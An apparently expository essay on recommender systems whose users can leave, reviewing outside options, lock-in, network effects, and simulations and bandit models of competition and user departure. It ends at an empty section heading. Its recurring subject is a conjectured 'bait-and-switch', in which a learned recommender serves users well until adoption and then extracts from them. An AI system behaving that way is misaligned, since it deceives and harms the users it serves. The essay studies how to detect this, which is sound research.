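# Recommender systems whose users can leave: outside options, competition and extraction after adoption

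## What a recommender is rewarded for, and where its users could go instead

A recommender system is software that chooses which few items or people, out of many, to show a user. Vendrov and Nixon's *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* gives the Facebook news feed, the YouTube homepage and Netflix as central examples. It treats search engines and shopping sites as less central because their users state a request first. Adults in the United States average 46 minutes a day on YouTube, 48 on TikTok and 61 on Netflix, according to Statista figures cited in *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024).

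All of these people did something else before they joined, and they could switch to something else tomorrow. Computer scientists have mostly studied how a recommender learns from the users it has, while economists have studied how firms treat customers who can and cannot leave. We need some vocabulary from both fields to ask how a recommender behaves when it must first win its users, and then when those users find it hard to leave.

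### Policies, rewards and discounting

A recommender's policy is the rule by which it turns what it observes into a recommendation. An engineer can write the rule by hand ("show whatever most people clicked yesterday") or can use reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error to maximise a reward summed over time. The usual mathematical frame is the Markov decision process. *RecoMind* (2025), a framework for training recommenders on the scale of a streaming feed, sets it out in the standard five parts:

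- The state is what the software knows about the user at that moment, for instance the last few items the user saw. A longer memory takes in more history, but the number of possible states grows exponentially with it.
- The action is the item, or list of items, that the recommender shows.
- The reward is a number computed from the user's feedback, such as a like or a dislike.
- The transition rule gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action.
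- The discount factor, γ, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count.

The policy's target is then the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. With γ = 0.9, a click ten steps ahead counts for about a third of a click now (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). With γ = 0.99, it counts for about nine tenths. With γ = 0, the policy pursues only the best immediate click. Treating a user well now for the sake of later rewards is therefore worthwhile only if γ is above 0, whether those rewards come from a contented user or a trapped one.

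A bandit algorithm handles a simpler case. It repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the reward of the one it picked. In the basic version, its picks do not change the user's state, so it only has to plan for its own learning. Suppose a blog can recommend articles on economics or on sport, and after three showings of each, economics has one click and sport has none. A rule that always follows the better record will never show sport again, although three showings are weak evidence. Choosing an option that looks worse now in order to learn about it, as the blog would by showing sport, is called exploration. Staying with economics is called exploitation, a technical term that does not refer to exploiting users. Full reinforcement learning also needs exploration, and *Value Function Decomposition in Markov Recommendation Process* (2025) builds random actions into its policy for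 that purpose.

### Engagement and user utility

Recommenders are usually rewarded for some form of engagement, such as clicks, time spent or requests for recommendations, because software can measure what users do. These measures may not reflect user utility, meaning what users gain from the service by their own standards. Much technical writing does not distinguish between engagement and utility. *Large Language Model driven Policy Exploration for Recommender Systems* (2025), for example, gives the aim of such training as "long-term user engagement/satisfaction".

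Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, illustrate the gap between what people consume and what they enjoy with a bowl of potato chips. A party guest has eaten most of the bowl without really noticing. The host cannot tell from the nearly empty bowl whether the guest loves chips or would be grateful if the bowl went to the other end of the room. A host who takes eating for enjoyment may make things worse by bringing more, though the same inference would be fairly safe with a bowl of salad. A platform that ranks videos by watch time has the host's problem, because it cannot tell from watch time alone whether users enjoy what they watch.

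The host in this story means well. Likewise, the platform in the model that Kleinberg and colleagues build on the story tries to maximise user welfare but misreads the data. A gap between engagement and utility therefore does not prove extraction. Extraction means raising the platform's own reward by giving users less, while still giving them enough that they stay.

Engagement and utility can also diverge when users choose perfectly well. In the model in *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024), a user sees two items per round and takes one or neither. Engagement is the discounted count of rounds in which the user takes an item, and utility is the discounted sum of what those items were worth to the user. Popular items have the same moderate average value for everybody. Niche items are worth (1 − p)/p to a small fraction p of users, the enthusiasts, and −1 to everyone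 else. If p is one per cent, an enthusiast values a niche item at 99, but taking it adds no more to engagement than taking a popular item in the same round. When enthusiasts are rare enough, the policy that maximises engagement always shows popular items and so never finds the enthusiasts.

Besbes and colleagues compare this with a policy that starts with one popular and one niche item, and drops the niche item when the user's choices make a taste for it seem less likely than at the start. At a discount factor of 0.99, the exploring policy loses 0.12% of engagement and gains 53.4% in utility. A platform that cares only about the present round would lose 10.6% of engagement for a 29.3% gain in utility. These percentages depend heavily on the assumption that an enthusiast's gain grows without limit as enthusiasts get rarer, so they should not be read as estimates for any real service. It is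 hard to say how wide the gap is in practice. Vendrov and Nixon called the usual metrics "only weakly correlated with what users care about", and in 2021 added a note conceding that the evidence for concrete harms was weak and speculative.

### The outside option

The outside option is the best thing a user can do instead of using this recommender. Besbes and colleagues model it as one more choice alongside the recommended items, with an average value of zero and random variation. If two popular items each have an average value of 1, the user picks one of them about 84% of the time and the outside option the other 16%.

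The value of the outside option depends on the person and the moment. *Recommendation and Temptation* describes how one of its authors ordered the nearly four-hour *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD from Netflix, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally watched it on a 15-hour flight, when there was less else to do. Anwar and colleagues also contrast a user who would otherwise be scrolling through bad news with a student who ought to be revising for an exam. A recommender may help the student most by recommending nothing.

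Three kinds of outside option matter here. The null alternative is to use no recommendation, and instead to read, sleep or keep one's existing contacts. Reed Hastings of Netflix has named sleep among his company's competitors. The local alternative is a simple rule that a user can follow with only nearby information. *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (Carvalho, 2022) simulates people who want to replace an unsatisfactory contact, and its local rule is to pick at random among that contact's own contacts. The third option is a rival recommender, which may have as wide a view of the network as the original recommender, as well as its own users and data.

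The condition for staying can now be written down. Let v be the utility a user expects from the service itself, b(n) the benefit that comes from the presence of n other users, and W the value of the outside option. The user stays if

v + b(n) ≥ W.

Kleinberg and colleagues use the same condition without b(n). In their model, a user free of impulses visits the platform only if the average value of an item is at least W, the value of the time spent elsewhere. When b(n) is included, v can fall as n grows, by as much as b(n) has risen, before anyone has a reason to leave.

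If the outside option is a rival service, W has its own network term, which grows with the rival's membership. All users might prefer to be together on the rival even though none of them would gain by moving alone. Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, use the term "collective switching costs" for cases where early choices constrain later ones in this way.

### Training as a monopolist

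A recommender trained as a monopolist has a fixed number of users. They may or may not click, but all of them are there at the next step, however bad the recommendations are. *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits* (Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) describes this as the traditional set-up for bandit algorithms, in which the policy affects the rewards but not the length of the interaction. Carvalho trained his recommenders in the same way. He acknowledges as a limitation that he simulated what happens if people keep using the only recommender on offer, whereas in the real world they would not use one that was bad enough.

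A model can include an outside option and still assume that users never leave permanently. In both *The Fault in Our Recommendations* and *Recommendation and Temptation*, a user who takes the outside option returns in the next round.

If a user gives one click at every step and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the user's future clicks are worth 99 clicks today. A recommendation that raises the chance of losing this user for good by one percentage point therefore has an expected loss of about one click, the same as a recommendation that gets no click. With γ = 0.9, the future clicks are worth only 9 today, and the expected loss is less than a tenth of a click. Monopolist training counts this loss as zero whatever γ is. It also underestimates the loss from exploration, because an experiment on a user who can leave may drive that user away, as Ben-Porat and colleagues point out.

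Attracting users is a different problem from keeping them. People who have not joined give the recommender no clicks or other data, and they will join only if they expect v + b(n) to be at least W. At launch, n is small and b(n) is close to zero, so v must nearly reach W on its own.

### Why users stay

Users may stay with a service whose recommendations have become worse, and they may do so for quite different reasons.

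*Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) defines direct network effects as occurring when each user's payoff from adopting a good, and the incentive to adopt it, increase as more others adopt it. Telephones are the classic example, and a social network where your friends already post is another. Network effects can also work through a related market, as when a large audience attracts people who make videos for it.

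Data network effects work through what the software learns. Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, model a product's value as a standalone part plus a learning function, which rises with the number of customers the firm has served until it reaches a ceiling. In their Google Maps example, more drivers supply more data, which improves the traffic predictions for all of them. Past customers still add to the product's value after they leave, whereas the benefit of having a friend on a service ends when the friend leaves. Popularity can also help users without any learning from data. Oxera's *Data enabled learning policy implications* (2021) gives the example of TripAdvisor, where more users write more reviews, which makes the service more valuable even if the company gets no better at learning from its customers.

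A switching cost ties a user to a service through that user's own past use. Klemperer describes it generally as an investment specific to the current seller, which the customer would have to repeat with a new one. A recommender can create a switching cost just by learning about a user, which Hagiu and Wright call within-user learning. This cost grows the longer a person uses the product, but there is no network effect, because what the software learns about one customer doesn't improve it for others. If the switching cost is c, an existing user stays as long as v + b(n) ≥ W − c, while a new user, who has no switching cost, joins only if v + b(n) ≥ W.

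Klemperer observes that the practice of charging locked-in customers more is clearest where firms can tell those customers apart from new ones. A personalised recommender is well placed to do the equivalent, because the state on which its policy acts already includes the user's history. This is an inference from the set-up, not an observation of any deployed system.

The inequality does not cover habit, because a user who acts from habit does not stop to check whether it holds. Kleinberg and colleagues model something close to this. Whenever an item appeals to the user's impulsive side, the user goes straight on to the next one. The deliberate side decides whether to leave only when an item lacks that appeal. The model produces long sessions of very little value, as well as users whose engagement climbs steadily until they quit "cold turkey", so rising engagement can precede a departure.

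Lock-in is when users stay with a service they would not choose afresh, because leaving takes money or effort. It is "seldom absolute", as Farrell and Klemperer put it. It is also hard to recognise from outside, since locked-in, satisfied and inattentive users may all produce the same record of daily visits. Experiments can partly distinguish them. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) found that requiring Google users to make an active choice of search engine barely raised the share of Bing, Microsoft's rival. Yet many users who were paid to try Bing came to rate it more highly and preferred to keep using it, and many whose default was changed to Bing did not change it back. Inattention and mistaken beliefs about quality explain more of this behaviour than the effort of switching, which explains little of it.

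Where customers are hard to dislodge, firms often set low prices to attract business and high prices afterwards, a pattern Klemperer calls "bargain-then-ripoff". Carvalho suggested, as future work, that a recommender trained against real alternatives might learn a similar bait-and-switch by itself, serving users well until they have adopted it and extracting from them afterwards. Whether the need to attract users improves what a recommender learns is a separate question from whether that improvement survives adoption.

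## Simulations of recommenders that users can refuse or replace

A simulation can record what every user gains from a recommendation, which a real platform's logs cannot, but the programmer has to decide what the simulated users want and how they choose. Carvalho built the simulation that comes closest to a recommender facing a real outside option, and he calls it a toy experiment. He first trained recommenders on users who had no alternative. He then let users switch between recommenders in separate runs, but those recommenders followed fixed rules and did not learn.

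### Users who ask for new contacts

The users in Carvalho's model are the nodes of a random network, and each is either a cooperator or a defector. Every user plays a Prisoner's Dilemma with each contact. Two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get 0. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 2 (the "temptation" payoff, T) and the cooperator loses 1 (S = −1). Each user therefore gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does, but a pair earns the most in total when both cooperate.

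A user's fitness is the sum of these payoffs over all contacts. Every so often a user A looks at a random contact B and copies B's strategy with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A))),

where f_A and f_B are the fitness of the two users and β sets how much the difference matters. Carvalho set β at 0.005 in his larger networks. A user there copies a contact who is 30 points ahead with a probability of only 0.54, so success spreads slowly and with a lot of noise.

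Users can also change their contacts. They try to replace only those who defect, and a formula of the same kind determines whether an attempt succeeds. The recommender only proposes replacements. It can search the entire network, whereas the local rule is limited to the dropped contact's own contacts.

Carvalho measures user utility by the game payoff, the good of society by the share of cooperators, and engagement by the number of requests for a new contact. Only a user with a defecting contact makes a request, so engagement in this model is a count of complaints. Requests are most frequent when the recommender always proposes defectors and least frequent when it always proposes cooperators. According to the thesis on which the 2022 preprint draws, in a network of 1,000 users the most engaging fixed rule received 71,487 requests, and a null policy that never supplied a new contact still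 received 62,763. Real users would presumably stop asking such a recommender. Engagement and utility conflict much more in this model than on a video site, where a click is sometimes a sign of satisfaction.

### Training without rivals

Carvalho trained two kinds of recommender. The engagement policy was rewarded for the total number of requests in a run, and the aligned policy for the number of cooperators at the end.

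He used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method of reinforcement learning. PPO runs the current policy, estimates how much better or worse each recommendation turned out than is usual for that situation, and makes the better ones more likely. It also limits how far each update can change the policy, because a large change based on noisy results can ruin a policy that was working. The policy is a small neural network that gives every user a score. Its inputs are each user's strategy and number of contacts, the same facts about the user who made the request, and totals for the whole network of users. In training, the software picks a user at random, with better chances for higher scores, so that it explores different recommendations. In evaluation, it always recommends the user with the highest score.

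The aligned policy did slightly better than the best fixed rule at most population sizes. With 30 users, it left 74% cooperating, compared with 72% for the best rule. With 500 users, a policy trained on 100 reached 68%, compared with 65%. The engagement policy was usually bad for cooperation. With 100 users, the version that drew the most requests received 5,050, about a fifth more than any fixed rule, and left 3% of users cooperating.

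The exception came at 30 users, where the best engagement policy proposed cooperators 90% of the time and left about half the population cooperating. Carvalho does not explain this, but the lengths of the runs suggest a reason. A run stopped once all users had the same strategy. When a fixed rule proposed random defectors, runs lasted about 470 steps and produced 300 requests. When the rule proposed random cooperators, users made requests half as often, but runs lasted about 1,660 steps and so produced 530 requests. With 500 users, proposing cooperators no longer had this advantage. Runs under the defector rule lasted 28,000 steps, close to the limit of 30,000, and produced twice as many requests as runs under the cooperator rule. How an engagement policy treats its users thus seems to depend partly on how much future engagement it could lose, even when no user can leave.

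A policy's behaviour also depended on the network it was trained in. When Carvalho moved the engagement policy trained on 30 users to a network of 100, it left 89% of the users cooperating and drew about as few requests as the least engaging fixed rule. An engagement policy trained on 10 users did even worse on engagement in a network of 1,000, drawing fewer requests than every fixed rule.

### Letting users switch

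For the competition runs, Carvalho gave each user a recommender as well as a strategy. From time to time, a user looks at a random contact and may copy that contact's recommender, with a probability that depends on the difference in fitness. He made β ten times larger for this choice because switching had hardly any effect at the original value. At the new value, a user has a 0.82 probability of copying the recommender of a contact who is 30 points ahead. Each recommender can propose only its own users.

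Each run had 1,000 users, and the results are averages over 30 runs. Carvalho lacked the computing power to train policies on networks of that size, so he used two fixed rules instead. A rule that proposes a random cooperator replaced the aligned policy, and one that proposes any user at random replaced the engagement policy. He chose these rules because they had scored highest on the two rewards. One rule started with 90% of the users and the other with 10%. The step counts in the table come from the thesis because the preprint omits them.

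| Run | Final share of cooperators | Requests | Final share of the starting majority | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local rule alone | 0.000 | 33,934 | – | 53,428 |
| Engagement policy alone | 0.064 | 71,487 | – | 99,819 |
| Aligned policy alone | 0.522 | 34,542 | – | 100,000 |
| Engagement policy enters a local majority | 0.000 | 39,301 | 0.925 | 59,731 |
| Aligned policy enters a local majority | 0.362 | 225,245 | 0.427 | 544,231 |
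| Aligned policy enters an engagement majority | 0.469 | 417,636 | 0.443 | 989,540 |
| Four fixed rules enter a local majority | 0.432 | 277,428 | 0.227 | 684,760 |

The engagement policy failed to spread against the local rule, whose share of users rose from 90% to 92.5%. The aligned policy grew from 10% of users to 57% against the local rule and to 56% against the engagement policy. Cooperation was 0.064 when everyone used the engagement policy and 0.469 when the aligned policy could enter. Carvalho concludes that competition between recommenders generally leaves the simulated society better off.

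In the caption of his table, he writes that users adopt both policies over the local rule, but in the text he concludes that they do not adopt the engagement policy. The numbers in the table support the conclusion in the text.

The step counts are a more serious problem. Carvalho gives a limit of 100,000 steps for all competition runs. Each request takes up a step, so no run should have more than 100,000 requests, yet three of the averages are between 225,000 and 418,000. The thesis shows that these runs lasted 544,000 to 990,000 steps, which would fit an actual limit of a million. The runs with a single recommender stopped at 100,000. The figures of 0.064 and 0.469 therefore come from populations of very different ages, and the size of the gap between them is uncertain. Its direction is easier to believe, because the aligned policy on its own reached 0.522 within 100,000 steps. In the network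 of 500 users, runs with the local rule averaged 76,570 steps despite a stated limit of 30,000, while runs with all the other rules stopped by 30,000. The local rule, which is the outside option in these experiments, therefore had more time than anything Carvalho compared it with.

The results also hold only for some settings. When Carvalho introduced four fixed rules into a population that was 90% local, the local rule lost its majority only if users changed recommenders roughly 3 to 10 times for every 100 other updates. He found the effects of competition less clear with 500 users than with 1,000, and he concedes in the thesis that the results are "not crystal clear".

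Even if the numbers are sound, they don't show whether competition makes a recommender learn to treat users well, because no recommender learned during these runs. Carvalho had built one rule to help users, and the population partly selected it. The losing "engagement maximiser" proposed people at random, which is a poor model of software trained on what keeps users busy. Users also copied contacts with high payoffs instead of judging recommenders by their recommendations, and a defector surrounded by cooperators has a high payoff whichever recommender found those cooperators. Finally, the simulations had no null alternative, since every user had to follow either the local rule or a recommender.

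### The bait-and-switch conjecture

Carvalho is most excited about future work on learning under competition, especially the simple case in which a recommender competes only with the null or the local alternative. He expects that before adoption, even a misaligned recommender would have to avoid doing harm and be slightly better than the alternative, because otherwise nobody would use it. After widespread adoption, when network effects make leaving harder, he expects it to switch to an "exploit mode", "caring less about user utility and more about [its] own". The idea already appears in the October 2021 thesis.

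He adds that this dynamic also occurs in the real world, but offers no evidence. His simulation could not have produced it, because the fixed rules make the same kind of recommendation whether a recommender serves 10% or 90% of the population. In his model, users also lose nothing by leaving, because they keep all their contacts when they change recommenders, including those who stay with the old one. In the condition for staying, v + b(n) ≥ W, the benefit b(n) from other users is close to zero at every n. A recommender with more members has more people to propose, but a cooperator picked at random from 50 is about as good a contact as one picked from 500.

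The two halves of the conjecture can fail separately. Competition may not improve what a recommender learns, for instance if users can't tell which service is better. Or a recommender may learn to serve users well and keep doing so, either because users react quickly when the service gets worse or because the learning algorithm never detects that they have stopped reacting.

### What a direct test would need

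A direct test must let users refuse the recommender while it is learning. In Carvalho's training runs, a bad recommendation led to another request. In the test, a user who expected less from the recommender than from the null alternative would make no request, and the recommender would lose both the reward and the data from it. The test could also use the local rule as the alternative, which is a much higher standard in some of Carvalho's networks. With 500 users, the null alternative left 2% of them cooperating and the local rule left 60%, though with the extra steps.

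The recommender's input must also distinguish between the situations before and after users are locked in, or it cannot treat them differently. Carvalho's neural network receives strategies and contacts, so it would need at least the current share of adopters, or a record of how long each user has been a member. The experimenter could train a second policy without this information. If both policies got worse at the same point, they would not be responding to adoption, unless the second was inferring it from something else, such as the number of contacts.

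Each run has to continue long after most users have joined, and the discount factor must be high enough for late rewards to matter. Carvalho trained with γ = 0.99 and counted each request as one step, so a reward 1,000 requests ahead counted for 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, of an immediate one. Runs in his network of 500 users had roughly 8,000 to 22,000 requests. A policy trained this way gains almost nothing from attracting users in order to exploit them later. With γ = 0.9999, a reward 1,000 requests ahead would count for about 0.9 of an immediate one. The runs should also end at unpredictable times. If the policy can predict the end, it can treat users badly in the last few steps without losing future reward, which would look like a bait-and-switch even in a population with no lock-in.

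In the control population, recommendations work the same way but users gain nothing from other people's membership, so b(n) is always zero. If the conjecture is right, v, the utility from the recommendations themselves, will fall below W after adoption when there are network effects and stay at or above W when there are none. The experimenter has to record v separately, because a user's total utility may keep rising as more friends join while the recommendations get worse.

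If v also fell in the control population, the likely explanation would be inertia. Users in Carvalho's competition runs seldom reconsider their recommender, so a policy could exploit the delay between a decline in service and users' response to it. That would still be extraction, but network effects would not be the cause. Varying how often users reconsider would help to distinguish inertia from network effects.

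An experimenter can test whether a policy has learned to make worse recommendations once most of the population has joined. The experimenter stops training and runs the policy twice on the same users, setting the adoption rate in its input to 10% in the first run and 90% in the second. Worse recommendations at 90% would show that the policy conditions its treatment of users on adoption. If recommendations get worse over time but don't differ between the two runs, the decline could have other causes, such as a gradual change in the network.

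### Rivals that learn from the users they win

Older simulations bear on the first half of the conjecture, that having to win users makes a recommender learn better. *The Perils of Exploration under Competition* (Aridor, Liu and colleagues, 2019) simulated two firms that learn only from the users they attract. *Competing Bandits* (Aridor, Mansour and colleagues, 2020) later combined these simulations with theorems about similar firms.

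Two firms compete for 2,000 users, who arrive one at a time. Each user uses one firm's service once and then leaves. The firm chooses which of ten versions of the service to offer, and the user is either satisfied (a reward of 1) or not (0). Both firms have the same ten versions, but neither knows at the start how good they are, and neither sees what happens to the other's users. A firm's reputation score is the average reward of its last 100 users, and each new user goes to the firm with the higher score. Before the competition starts, both firms get a "warm start" of 20, 250 or 500 users each.

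The firms choose a bandit algorithm in advance, and each wants the largest possible share of the users. The greedy algorithm always offers the version that looks best on the evidence so far. A second algorithm does the same 95% of the time and otherwise offers a version at random. A third, Thompson sampling, keeps a range of plausible values for the quality of each version, draws one value at random from each range, and offers the version with the highest draw. A version with little evidence has a wide range, so its draw is sometimes high enough for the algorithm to try it again, while this seldom happens for a version that has failed many times. Without competition, Thompson sampling does best in the long run and the greedy algorithm, which never explores, does worst.

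Competition can reverse that order. The share of users that Thompson sampling wins from a greedy rival depends on the length of the warm start and on how the quality of the ten versions varies:

| Quality of the ten versions | 20 users | 250 users | 500 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many very good and very bad ones ("Heavy-Tail") | 31% | 72% | 75% |
| Spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75 ("Uniform") | 44% | 52% | 58% |
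| One at 0.7, nine at 0.5 ("Needle-in-Haystack") | 68% | 62% | 65% |

With a short warm start, exploration damages a firm's reputation while users are comparing the two firms. The firm then loses the users it would have learned from, and its service falls further behind, which Aridor and colleagues call a "death spiral". In the Heavy-Tail case with 20 initial users, the market settled on one firm after 68 rounds on average, and in at least half of the runs all the users went to the same firm from the beginning. Exploration does less harm in the Needle-in-Haystack case, where no version is very bad, and the better algorithm wins even with a short warm start.

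These results are evidence against the idea that competition alone forces a recommender to learn well. A firm in this model must look good early, which is different from learning well. The result depends on how strictly users follow reputation. When one user in ten picks a firm at random, Thompson sampling's share in the Heavy-Tail case rises from 43% after 2,000 users to 76% after 10,000, because even the firm with the worse reputation keeps getting users to learn from. Without such users, its share stays at about 30% however long the competition lasts. A recommender that explores might lose fewer users to a fixed outside option than to a rival, since the outside option does not improve in the meantime, but Aridor and colleagues did not simulate this.

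#### The firm that arrives first

If one firm serves 200 users before its rival appears, it can explore without losing anyone. Thompson sampling then becomes its best choice in all three cases, provided the head start is long enough. The entrant usually does best with the greedy algorithm. Users as a whole fare better than when both firms start together, and almost as well as if a single firm had served everyone with Thompson sampling.

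The head start is also very hard to overcome. In the Heavy-Tail case, a greedy entrant facing an incumbent that uses Thompson sampling gets only 12% of the users who arrive after it enters, although it would get 69% if both firms started together. The incumbent benefits from both the data and the reputation it gained from the first 200 users, and Aridor and colleagues measured the two advantages separately. Removing only the reputation raised the entrant's share to 15%, while removing only the data raised it to 34%. Data thus matters more than reputation for an incumbent that explores well, but the two matter about equally for incumbents that use the simpler algorithms.

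This is a data network effect that was not built into the model, and the second half of the conjecture requires it. Earlier users have made the incumbent better than any newcomer, so it could offer later users somewhat less and still be their best choice. The firms in these simulations never do this. Each firm learns from the same reward its users receive, and it gains nothing by lowering that reward. The algorithms are also designed to ignore market share, so they could not change their behavior after winning. The incumbent's advantage may leave room for extraction, but the simulations do not show whether a learning algorithm would find and use it.

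Aridor and colleagues also include a monopolist for comparison. They assume that it chooses the greedy algorithm because that is the cheapest to deploy. In a footnote, they explain that its users implicitly have no outside option, since even a poor service is better for them than none, and they consider this plausible for free services such as Yelp or Google. Users do about equally well under this monopolist and under two firms that start together, because all three firms are greedy. This doesn't show that monopoly is harmless, since a monopolist whose users could leave would have to attract them, and this one does not.

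### Choosing a recommender and giving one up

The users simulated by Aridor and colleagues all want the same thing. When tastes differ, the freedom to switch can help a minority even if no recommender improves. Buhayh, McKinnie and Burke (2025) show this in *Decoupled Recommender Systems* with SMORES, a simulator in which consumers can choose among several recommenders that draw on the same catalogue. They took 600 people from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, and exaggerated the preference for Westerns among the 10% who had shown that they liked them. One recommender offers popular films in the genres a consumer has clicked on, and the other offers only Westerns.

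With the mainstream recommender alone, fans of Westerns got much less utility than everyone else. Buhayh and colleagues then added the specialised recommender and let consumers reconsider their choice every 30 days. Under one rule, consumers switched when their average utility, weighted towards recent experience, fell below a threshold. Under the other, each consumer used a bandit algorithm that sometimes tried the less familiar recommender. Under both rules, fans of Westerns gained a great deal and the other consumers lost little. Mainstream producers lost some income because they could no longer count on clicks from people who did not much like their films.

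The gain came from better matching. Each recommender learned its consumers' tastes, but neither changed its approach to attract more consumers or to profit from those it had. Consumers also had to pick a film every day, however poor the list was. A recommender charges producers 0.01 for each of the five films it displays and 0.1 for a click, so it earns 0.15 per consumer per day even if the consumer likes none of the films. Its income depends only on how many consumers it has. Buhayh and colleagues do not report recommender income, and they plan to let consumers click on nothing in later work. With that option, and with recommenders that learn to maximise their income, SMORES could test part of the conjecture, though it would still lack a network effect among consumers.

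*Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026), a short conference abstract, simulates users who can leave altogether. Each simulated user learns with a habitual system, which repeats what has been rewarding, and a planning system, which works out the consequences of an action. The value the user gives an action is a weighted average of the two systems' values, so a low weight on planning describes an impulsive person. In the simulation, brief use of social media can drift into prolonged use, which has unpleasant after-effects.

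Livella and colleagues first let these users interact with a recommender that optimised only for engagement. Users for whom most content was addictive mostly became compulsive users, while those for whom most content was not addictive gradually gave up the platform for healthier activities. The freedom to leave therefore protected the users who were least at risk. This result suggests caution about the first half of the conjecture, because a recommender can win and keep users who choose out of habit without being good for them. In Carvalho's model, by contrast, users always recognise a bad contact and want to be rid of it.

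The proposed remedy is a second module that works against the first. The engagement module gets +1 when the user accepts a recommendation and −1 when the user rejects it. The second module gets +1 when the user avoids content and −1 for prolonged use. When the two modules learned separately, compulsive use declined, but many users eventually left altogether, which Livella and colleagues regard as a threat to the platform's sustainability. Slowing the engagement module's learning helped. Results were more stable still when every interaction updated both modules, and users then tended to alternate between social media and healthy activities.

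The abstract gives no figures for these outcomes. Livella and colleagues acknowledge that their users are synthetic and simplified, that the model has no social interaction, and that some compulsive use persisted in difficult conditions. The simulated platform also has no rival. Its restraint comes from a reward that the designers added by hand, and a company paid for engagement might well remove that reward after seeing that users had left.

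## Models of a single recommender whose users can leave

None of the people in Carvalho's simulations could stop using recommendations. Mathematical models can isolate the case where users can stop, using a single recommender and no network effects, so that a user's only alternative is to do something else. In the condition for staying, b(n) is then zero and W is fixed, so only the risk of losing or boring a user can restrain the recommender.

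### Learning from users who may not come back

In the "departing bandits" model of Ben-Porat and colleagues, T users arrive one after another, and the recommender offers each user one category of item at a time. If the user clicks, the recommender receives a reward of 1 and the user stays for another recommendation. If the user does not click, the recommender receives nothing and the user may leave for good. The probabilities of clicking and leaving depend on the category and on the user's type, which the recommender cannot observe. Its choice of recommendations therefore affects both its reward and how long it can learn about each user.

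Suppose first that all users are of the same type. They click on a category with probability P and, after ignoring a recommendation, leave with probability Λ. Each recommendation then loses the user with probability Λ(1 − P), so the user stays for 1/(Λ(1 − P)) recommendations on average. The expected number of clicks per user is

P / (Λ(1 − P)).

Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that the best policy always recommends the category with the highest value of this ratio, which may not be the one with the most clicks per recommendation. For example, a sensational category might have P = 0.6 and Λ = 0.5, and a duller one P = 0.5 and Λ = 0.1. The sensational category loses a fifth of the remaining users at each step and brings 3 clicks per user, while the duller one loses a twentieth and brings 10. A recommender trained as if users could not leave would choose the sensational category. Some companies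 now train deployed recommenders to bring users back, so the reward directly accounts for the loss of users.

With two types of user, the best policy may have to switch from one kind of recommendation to another. In a numerical example from Ben-Porat and colleagues, applied here to a blog with articles on economics and sport, every user leaves after ignoring one recommendation. Type x makes up 40% of users and clicks on economics with probability 0.5 and on sport with probability 0.4. For type y, the other 60%, the probabilities are 0.28 and 0.39. Sport is the better first recommendation, with an average click probability of 0.394 against 0.368 for economics. The best policy recommends sport six times and economics from the seventh recommendation on.

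It switches because type-x users are slightly more likely than type-y users to click on sport, so each click slightly raises the probability that the remaining user is of type x. This probability has risen from 40% to about 44% by the time of the switch. Economics is still a little less likely than sport to get the next click. But a type-x user will give an average of one further click if shown only economics, and two thirds of a click if shown only sport. This gain outweighs the clicks lost if the user is of type y.

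After a type-y user has clicked on sport several times, the chance of a click suddenly falls from 0.39 to 0.28, and the user becomes more likely to leave. This happens because the recommender has wrongly guessed that the user is the other type, and it gains nothing from the user's disappointment. Recommendations that get worse the longer someone has been a user can therefore resemble a bait-and-switch, but they are not enough to prove extraction.

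The switch hardly matters in this example. Fewer than one user in 200 stays long enough to see it, and it adds less than one click per 50,000 users compared with always recommending sport. If both types prefer the same category, the best policy always recommends that one. It also sticks to a single category if the types have opposite tastes, so that a click on either category is evidence that the user is the type that likes that category best.

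A real recommender would have to learn the click probabilities. Its regret is the number of clicks it loses compared with a recommender that knew the best policy from the start. The algorithm that Ben-Porat and colleagues use treats a complete policy, such as "sport six times, then economics", as one option of a bandit. It tries a policy on one user, records the total clicks, and gives the next user the policy whose value could plausibly be highest given the results so far. Since few users stay long, it can ignore policies that switch very late. With two types and two categories, regret after T users grows no faster than √T · ln T, so the average loss per user shrinks towards zero. Going from 10,000 users to a million reduces the bound on that average by a factor of about seven.

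The threat of departure thus slows learning without preventing it, but the model makes learning easier in two ways. First, new users keep arriving however badly the recommender treated earlier ones. Second, the same reward can represent either engagement or user utility. Ben-Porat and colleagues remark that counting clicks as the user's gain would produce the same model, so the recommender's interests coincide with its users' interests and it has nothing to extract from them.

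Users may also leave temporarily. *Exploration, Exploitation, and Engagement in Multi-Armed Bandits with Abandonment* (2022) considers services such as TikTok, whose users may give up and come back later. The chance that they give up depends on their earlier experience as well as the current item, so the recommender should explore when a user is less likely to leave. For example, it could risk a few bad recommendations after a run of good ones.

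A user who leaves early also supplies very little data. *Optimizing recommendations under abandonment risks* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newsletter that can carry one, two or three advertisements, worth $10, $20 or $30 to its operator. Each user has a level of patience, which rises after a good experience and falls after a bad one. If a user whose patience is down to 1 leaves with probability 0.9 on receiving three advertisements, the operator can observe this user's response to three advertisements at that patience level at most 1/0.9 ≈ 1.1 times on average, which is too little data for any algorithm to learn much from.

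Wang and colleagues therefore pool data from similar users. To find them, the operator starts with a safe choice, such as a newsletter with a valuable coupon, and groups new users who respond to it alike. Wang and colleagues prove that the operator's loss is small if its estimates of rewards and leaving probabilities are accurate. The method depends on early behaviour predicting well when someone will later leave. It also gives an operator a reason other than locking newcomers in to treat them gently, since it can learn from users who stay.

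### How much a platform takes when users can quit

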